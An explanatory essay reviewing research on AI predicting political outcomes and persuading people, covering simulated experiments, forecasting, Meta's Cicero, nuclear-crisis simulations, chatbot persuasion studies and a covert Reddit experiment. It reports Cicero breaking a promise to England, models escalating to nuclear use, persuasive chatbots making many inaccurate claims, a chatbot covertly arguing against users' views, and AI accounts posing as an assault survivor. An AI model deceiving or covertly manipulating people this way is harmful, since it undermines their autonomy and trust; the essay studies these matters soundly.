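Someone who wants to influence an electorate needs to know how a particular message would change opinion. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict such changes. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, had GPT-4 simulate participants who saw each version of the material, and compared the average answers across versions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

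*Nature* published the final version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* in July 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) report that the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results stayed high for studies that were not public when its training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing results from that data. The correlation was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of pooled experts.

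GPT-4 also overestimated the effects. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, its predictions were roughly twice the real effects, and human forecasters made the same mistake. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, and the predictions correctly identify the best message even though they double its effect.

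Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the *Nature* data with a stricter standard. They tested whether GPT-4's predictions were reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human results in 156 comparisons that the original experimenters had made hypotheses about. GPT-4 met this standard in 58 comparisons. Always predicting no effect would have met it in 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, because many real effects are small.

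GPT-4 still showed some insight. It passed in 16 cases where predicting no effect failed, while a simulation with no real response to the treatments would have passed in between one and two. Its squared error was only 10 per cent below that of always predicting zero, but fell to 66 per cent below when Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions using results from the other studies. GPT-4 was apparently much better at judging which treatments work than how well they work, and real experiments could correct much of the error in its predicted effect sizes.

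Newer models can still get the size of an effect badly wrong. Shao and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, to simulate participants in two published experiments that told people how many of their compatriots support action on climate change. Real participants' beliefs about such norms shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, and the simulated participants' beliefs by 0.065. This time the model underestimated the effect, so halving every prediction would not reliably correct the errors.

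Behaviour seems harder to predict than opinion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small and fairly old models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on data from a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors in estimating the effects of the eleven interventions were about twice as large, at around 9 points against 4.

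The largest errors were about what people did. Among real participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with environmental action. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, the correlation was 0.39, and one style of prompting raised it to 0.75. The simulated people acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people did. Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic individual answers increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. A campaign that tested its simulated voters only against an ordinary opinion poll would have missed these errors.

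A campaign that targets its messages also needs to know whom each one works on. *The AI interviewer* describes using GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The replication recovered 76 per cent of the main effects, meaning the average results of treatments, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the result depends on something else, such as the person's party. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that in another test, on published field experiments, GPT-4 was right about 78 per cent of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and studies outside the West.

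The most favourable recent result comes from a test in which models forecast study results directly, without simulating people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 from always predicting zero. About 80 per cent of results fell within the models' 80 per cent ranges, so their stated uncertainty was also roughly right.

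Twenty-one papers is a small sample, and a few of them account for much of the error. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, had a mean squared error of 0.030 on the same papers, so newer models seem to be better at this. It isn't clear how much of the improvement over earlier studies comes from the models and how much from asking them to predict the effect directly instead of simulating hundreds of participants. Whether a chatbot can predict these effects is a separate question from whether it can change voters' minds in conversation.

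### Negotiation and simulated crises

Politicians bargain with each other, unlike survey respondents. A common test of whether AI systems can bargain is Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that had played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

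Cicero combined a planner with a language model. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, and chose Cicero's moves based on those predictions. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the planned moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much. The planner kept its predictions close to how people play. If it had learned only by playing against copies of itself, it might have developed habits that human allies would not have understood.

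Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues examined its games and disputed this in a 2023 survey of AI deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, promised to protect England in the North Sea, and then told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Cicero's developers had designed its messages to match its plans at the time of writing, so it could make a promise it planned to keep and then break it after the plan changed. That could explain many broken promises, but it explains this one less convincingly, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it promised to protect England.

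Cicero's scores are still weak evidence that it could manipulate people. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and human players. Cicero kept winning, but mostly through better tactics, and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Planning is also easier in the game than in a legislature, because every player knows the rules and can see all the pieces.

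Researchers have also put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary nations. All five tended to escalate conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game.

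Such results are evidence of the models' propensities in a game, but they can't show whether a model understands real leaders, because there is no real crisis to check them against. Max Lamparth and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2024 by giving the same fictional crisis between the US and China to national security experts and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular actions. When the models simulated discussion within a team, the members were implausibly harmonious. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A model with that limitation would be little help in predicting how a change of leader affects a crisis.

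### Forecasting political events

Forecasts can be checked against real events. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, people and AI systems assign probabilities to events, and the platform scores their forecasts once the outcome is known. A good forecaster's 70 per cent predictions should come true about seven times in ten.

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI systems could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on its own benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question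 in the Cup was whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the tournament result, because it is consistent with the benchmark and Preseen's AI had already come third in the spring cup. Still, a few surprising outcomes can change the ranking in a single tournament. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI company, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than the results of stringent contests.

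The leading forecasting systems are specialised products, mostly made by start-ups, that combine several language models, give them data and have them debate the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Customers already buy the forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the British start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government.

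Much of the advantage appears to come from the amount of research an AI can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. *Telling the Future* also credits the systems' ability to base almost every step on how often similar things have happened before. These methods are effective for forecasting politics, but they don't require a detailed model of how an institution makes decisions. Someone who knows that most bills of a certain kind die in committee can forecast the next one well without knowing who blocks them.

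### Faking what institutions read

Someone can interfere with an institution without being able to forecast what it will do. Governments learn what the public wants from letters, consultations and visible public debate, and all of these can be faked. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people without their consent. A college student who supported net neutrality had submitted over 7 million under invented names. The commission had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived and went ahead with it, so the comments may not have affected the outcome.

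None of this required a language model, but simple software tends to produce repetitive text that investigators can trace. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to the government's website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. He later withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

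In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice when an email was written by AI. They sent about 35,000 emails on six political issues to some 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the others, and the researchers assigned them at random. On three issues, legislators replied to both kinds equally often. On the other three, the reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for the GPT-3 emails.

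A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but not that the legislator read it or changed a vote. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so the small gap on three issues may have closed since. If offices respond to AI-written letters by trusting all letters less, genuine constituents will lose influence too, and someone who wanted to silence them could do so without persuading any legislators.

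*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of AI agents that work together to imitate a community, whereas separate fake letters imitate only individuals. Such a swarm could run thousands of accounts with lasting identities, join existing groups, try out messages and adjust them to the reactions. A legislator or journalist might mistake the result for a spontaneous change in public opinion. Nick Bostrom, who described a scenario of social manipulation by an AI in 2014, is a co-author. The warning is based on what the components can already do, and the paper reports no case in which a swarm changed a political decision. Schroeder and colleagues consider the eventual impact an open question.

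### From forecasting to intervening

Someone can forecast a result accurately without knowing how to change it. Suppose 50 legislators sympathise with a bill and 50 don't. Of the sympathisers, 90 per cent vote for it, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Lobbyists visit 40 of the sympathisers and 10 of the others, but have no effect on anyone. Of the 50 legislators visited, 37 vote for the bill (36 sympathisers and one other), or 74 per cent. Of the 50 not visited, 13 do, or 26 per cent. A forecaster who knew only about the visits could predict the votes fairly well, but an organiser who paid for more visits to help pass the bill would be wasting money.

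An Astral Codex Ten essay distinguishes three kinds of forecast that this example combines. An ordinary forecast predicts whether the bill will pass. A conditional forecast estimates how likely it is to pass if the lobbyists visit, and a causal forecast estimates what difference the visits make. About a year before the essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. At least one company tries to produce causal forecasts by having an AI work through many combinations of circumstances, but nobody has published a study of how well this works.

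Testing causal forecasts is difficult because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Vivalt's trials also test causal forecasts, because random assignment shows what each intervention caused, and the models predicted those results well. But researchers chose and carried out the interventions in those trials, and the people affected usually had no reason to defeat them.

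Political opponents often do have a reason, and they can look ahead. An AI system could predict all three legislators' rankings perfectly, put B against C to get the ban, and end up with no change in the law because legislator 2 saw what it was doing.

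## Can AI systems change what people believe and do?

Persuading people is a different skill from understanding them. An adviser can completely misjudge a client and still change her mind if he happens to have a good argument. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure persuasion directly, by how much a chat with a language model shifts people's agreement with a statement on a 0-to-100 scale.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

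*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message.

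The researchers then estimated how much various changes added:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, freely available models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
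| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training could easily matter more than size. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet it shifted opinion by 10.5 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted it by 11.8. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than the gain between two versions of GPT-4o.

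The training for persuasion took two forms. Training models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. The method that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o's August 2024 version. So a campaign or a fraudster wouldn't need access to a leading company's best model.

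The researchers' comparison of eight prompts reveals more about how the persuasion worked. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Moral reframing (arguing from the other person's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's experiences and listening without judging) both depend heavily on the listener, and both did worse than the bare instruction to persuade.

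Many of the models' claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, judged 81 per cent of 466,769 claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When GPT-4o (March 2025) was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimate that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start, while nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

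The false claims may not be what persuaded people. They may just be a by-product of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Voters in three countries

People often have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about policy. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could influence people's opinions of candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, 2,306 US citizens stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, and then talked to a chatbot that favoured one of the candidates. The participants knew that the chatbot would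 try to persuade them.

The effects were smaller than in the British study. The health website The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The chatbots changed opponents' views more than they strengthened supporters', and the same was true of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. The effects reached double digits in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

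*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, points out that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is a little unfair because an advertisement takes seconds, whereas the chatbot had three rounds of conversation with someone who had agreed to take part. A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale also might not change any votes, since a person who moves from 10 to 14 still prefers Trump.

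Facts were again important. Lin and colleagues identified 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations, and supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, ahead of emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-wing candidates than for their opponents, despite instructions to stick to the facts. One of the researchers, Gabriela Czarnek, suggested to the Polish Press Agency's Science in Poland that models reproduce inequalities in the information people share.

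### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Neither study compared AI with human persuaders, and the studies that had done so by early 2025 had conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven of them, with 17,422 participants. The AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The models ranged from GPT-3 (2020) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

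That average combines very different experiments. In seven of the twelve comparisons, the AI and the human each contributed a single written message, often of fewer than 200 words, so the AI could not benefit from writing faster or writing more. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the format, the topic and the model together, AI did relatively better in conversations. They warn that this may be a statistical accident, because they had only twelve results to fit.

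In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system of AI agents repeat the review. The system pooled eight studies and estimated AI's advantage at 0.14 standard deviations. Only one of the two reviews' estimates is clearly above zero, though the paper describes them as being in close agreement. The automated review also included comparisons with messages that no human had written, and one study that measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages changed their minds. Neither average helps much in judging how persuasive current models are in conversation.

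In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in an online quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive to persuade, both for right answers and for wrong ones. Its advantage shrank over repeated interactions. The human persuaders were not experts, so the study doesn't show how AI would compare with the best human persuaders.

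*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. The six AI models used as persuaders ranged from GPT-4o to two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, these models and the human persuaders argued for the same ten British policy positions. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

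The researchers tried to find skilled human persuaders and motivate them. They began with 132 ordinary online workers. For a stronger group, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and took 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

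| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted opinion, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. In an analysis that treats both experiments alike, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. No individual did better than the AI's average. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect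 of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's 13.9.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The money was real, but the amount was small and participants had only just received it.

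### Why quantity works

Unrestricted AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies about as short and as slow as the debaters'. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness, and once the researchers controlled for it, whether the persuader was human made no significant difference. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75 per cent. Participants could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate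 correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Making many claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who makes many claims may also be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener, even without understanding the listener. In a hypothetical example, 40 claims support a policy and only one of them would change a particular person's mind. A persuader who understands her needs to make only that claim, while one who knows nothing about her has a 30 per cent chance of including it by picking 12 claims at random and a 92.5 per cent chance by picking 37.

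The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 in messages of similar length but was only as persuasive as the debaters, so they persuaded more per claim. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies at the same time. A long reply that arrives instantly may leave the reader less chance to think of objections, whatever it contains.

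*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* suggested another explanation, that AI persuades by expressing more conviction than people do. The 2026 experiments supported this explanation less well. The AI hedged less than the human persuaders but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead in persuasiveness.

Much of the persuasion in these experiments therefore doesn't require a deep understanding of the listener. A system can outdo a world champion by supplying more material, much as o3 persuaded people in Moore and colleagues' game while asking them almost nothing. Models may also adapt to the people they talk to. When limited to human length and speed, the AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, so it must choose or phrase its arguments well.

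The participants' impressions are a poor guide here. They rated the restricted AI as more human than the unrestricted one but felt 6.8 points less understood by it on a 100-point scale. The same models wrote the messages for both, so some of the feeling of being understood apparently came from the length and speed of the replies.

### The dispute over personalisation

If insight into the listener matters little, personal information about them should add little. The 2025 study estimated that it added only 0.4 points, but other researchers have reported much larger benefits. The studies compare personalised messages with different baselines, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

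Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) that people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used matching messages. But the study compared messages tailored to liberals with messages tailored to conservatives, so it does not show how much a matching message improves on a general one. Suppose people rate a matching message at 60, a general one at 59 and one aimed at the other side at 54. Personalisation is then worth 6 points compared with the message aimed at the other side, but only 1 point compared with the general message.

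*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) suggests that such a gap is realistic. In its two studies of donation appeals, messages personalised for the wrong type of person consistently did worst, while correctly personalised messages beat general ones in only one of the studies. A persuader that personalises on a bad guess may therefore harm its own cause, and the studies of digital twins suggest that models often guess badly about individuals.

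The most widely cited figure comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 820 people debated either a human or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents had basic details about the person they were debating, such as age and sex. People who debated GPT-4 when it had these details had 81.7 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. For example, if 40 per cent of people moved closer after debating a human, 55 per cent would do so after debating GPT-4 with these details.

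The figure thus combines the effect of replacing a human with an AI and the effect of providing personal details. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This hints that the details helped, but the fact that one result is significant and the other isn't doesn't establish that the two differ. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites almost the same figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, describes the matter as settled, and personalises the messages of every model in its own experiment.

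Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared personalised models with otherwise identical ones, which isolates the effect of personal information. They told some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on participants' opinions, demographic details and political views. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one point in every version. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison and found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a general one.

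The choice of measure also matters. Matz and colleagues asked how persuasive people found a message and how much they would donate, while the larger studies measured changes in opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which an AI's emotional language changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on how much they gave. People can rate a message that sounds meant for them as persuasive, or say they would donate more, without changing their minds.

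A conversation also gives an "unpersonalised" model plenty of information about a person, because people explain what they think as they go. The small effect in the 2025 study measures the added benefit of having some of this information in advance. None of these experiments tested what a chatbot could do with months of someone's private conversations. In the insurance example, facts about policies may be enough to persuade most people, while the story about the client's father would matter only to her.

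### How long the effects last

A shift would matter little if it disappeared by the next day. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' election study.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. People in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

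So most of the effect disappears, but some of it lasts for months. That is evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for so long. The result doesn't show whether talking to the same chatbot every day would sustain the effect, or whether the chatbot's influence would fade, as Claude's did in the quiz experiment.

### Limits of the experiments

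Every conversation was in text, which suits a system whose advantage is writing quickly. The human persuaders in the 2026 study could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. They also couldn't use their voice, face or standing in the neighbourhood, as a canvasser at the door can. Persuader and listener were strangers, so the results don't establish that an AI could out-argue a friend or a family doctor.

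The participants were mostly online workers who had agreed to take part for pay. Akbulut and colleagues, whose own experiments included India, note that earlier research concentrated on public policy and on people in the US and UK. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly every subgroup they examined, with a larger lead among people who knew less about the issue. The much smaller shifts in Lin and colleagues' presidential experiment suggest that results for policy positions may not apply to firmer commitments.

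People may be more guarded when they distrust the source. ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics when participants perceived it as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. A campaign's chatbot would face this problem unless the campaign hid its involvement.

An AI system would also need people willing to talk to it. The policy conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people may want to discuss housing policy with an AI for that long outside a paid survey. If one voter in a hundred did, and each shifted by 13 points, average opinion would move by 0.13 points.

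## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Most participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to hear an argument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) call this "enforced exposure" in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* and point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. Outside a study, people can avoid persuasive chatbots, so a conversation with one may have a large effect on the people who have it but little effect on the public as a whole.

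### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The political scientist Joshua Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert AI persuasion in a preregistered field experiment. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's original view. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

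Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 0-to-100 scale, these shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The 9-point shift is close to the average effect in the 2025 British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the open conversation worked about as well as one would expect from laboratory results.

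On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. Each point means that one person in a hundred gave a different answer, not that people moved one step on a scale of agreement.

The true covert effect could be zero. With roughly 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. Even the top of that range, about 0.12, is a third of the open conversation's effect.

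Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. His comparison supports this, but the open and covert treatments differed in other ways. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a covert argument made in the first week. A chatbot that hides its aim also can't fill a conversation with dozens of claims about one policy, as the most persuasive chatbots did in the laboratory. The small covert effect could come from too few arguments, fading or the need to hide the aim.

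The covert chatbot also waited for the policy to come up. One that kept raising it would have had more chances to persuade users, but they would have been more likely to notice. An economic policy probably comes up less often than a user's health, work or marriage, so the result may not apply to those subjects.

### Where the effect goes

A covert chatbot can persuade only the users who raise the subject, and only if they read what it writes. If 30 per cent of users ask about the policy, half of them read the answer closely, and the answer shifts those readers by 9 points, the average shift among all users is 0.3 × 0.5 × 9 = 1.35 points. If friends and news reports then undo half of that shift, about 0.7 points remain. These shares are invented to illustrate how a few ordinary obstacles could reduce a laboratory effect to roughly the size Kalla found.

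Getting people to start a conversation with an AI may be harder than getting them to continue it. Participants in the 2025 British study had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

Opponents can also weaken a chatbot's influence without answering its arguments. When DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it became 28 per cent less effective at correcting their misconceptions about economics. In the transcripts, people who had read the warning pushed back more and were less receptive, which may explain the drop. Users of Kalla's covert chatbot received no such warning, but opponents would soon issue one about a chatbot that became known for taking sides.

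Campaigns already use AI for open persuasion, and their results give a rough idea of how many people will talk to it. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had chatbots text voters. The Democratic firm Vector Political said its over 3 million texts led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 12 per 1,000 texts.

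To estimate the effect on votes, this rate can be combined with the results of Lin and colleagues' election study. David Rand, one of its senior authors, told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 US participants switched their voting intention, as Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports. About a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If a campaign sends one text each to a million voters, the calculation is:

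| Step | Assumption | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | – | 1,000,000 |
| Have a conversation | 1.17% | 11,700 |
| Switch their intention | 1 in 25 | 470 |
| Still intend to switch a month later | 1 in 3 | 160 |

This probably overstates the campaign's effect. Some of the people who reply will already support the candidate, an exchange of texts may be shorter than the conversations in the study, and Rand himself notes that intentions aren't votes. But if Vector texted the same people several times, the share of voters who talked was higher than 1.17 per cent.

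### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich covertly tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in any study. For months, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes the experiment, which came to light in April 2025.

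The AI accounts had invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also used a second language model to infer each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and gave this information to the model that wrote the replies.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The forum's members had not consented, and its rules banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written comments. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers replied that the study was low-risk, that an ethics committee had approved it, and that malicious groups could already do the same thing on a larger scale. A university spokesperson said the committee had advised the researchers to comply fully with the platform's rules, but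 that this advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The case is good evidence that AI accounts with made-up lives can argue with people on a busy forum for months before its members find out. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, but not all. The researchers never published a final analysis, so the case is poor evidence of how much such accounts change people's minds. Even a reliable success rate would be hard to apply elsewhere, because members of r/changemyview ask for counterarguments and a persuader there already has their attention. Readers may also be responding to the supposed experience rather than the argument when an account claims to belong to an assault survivor.

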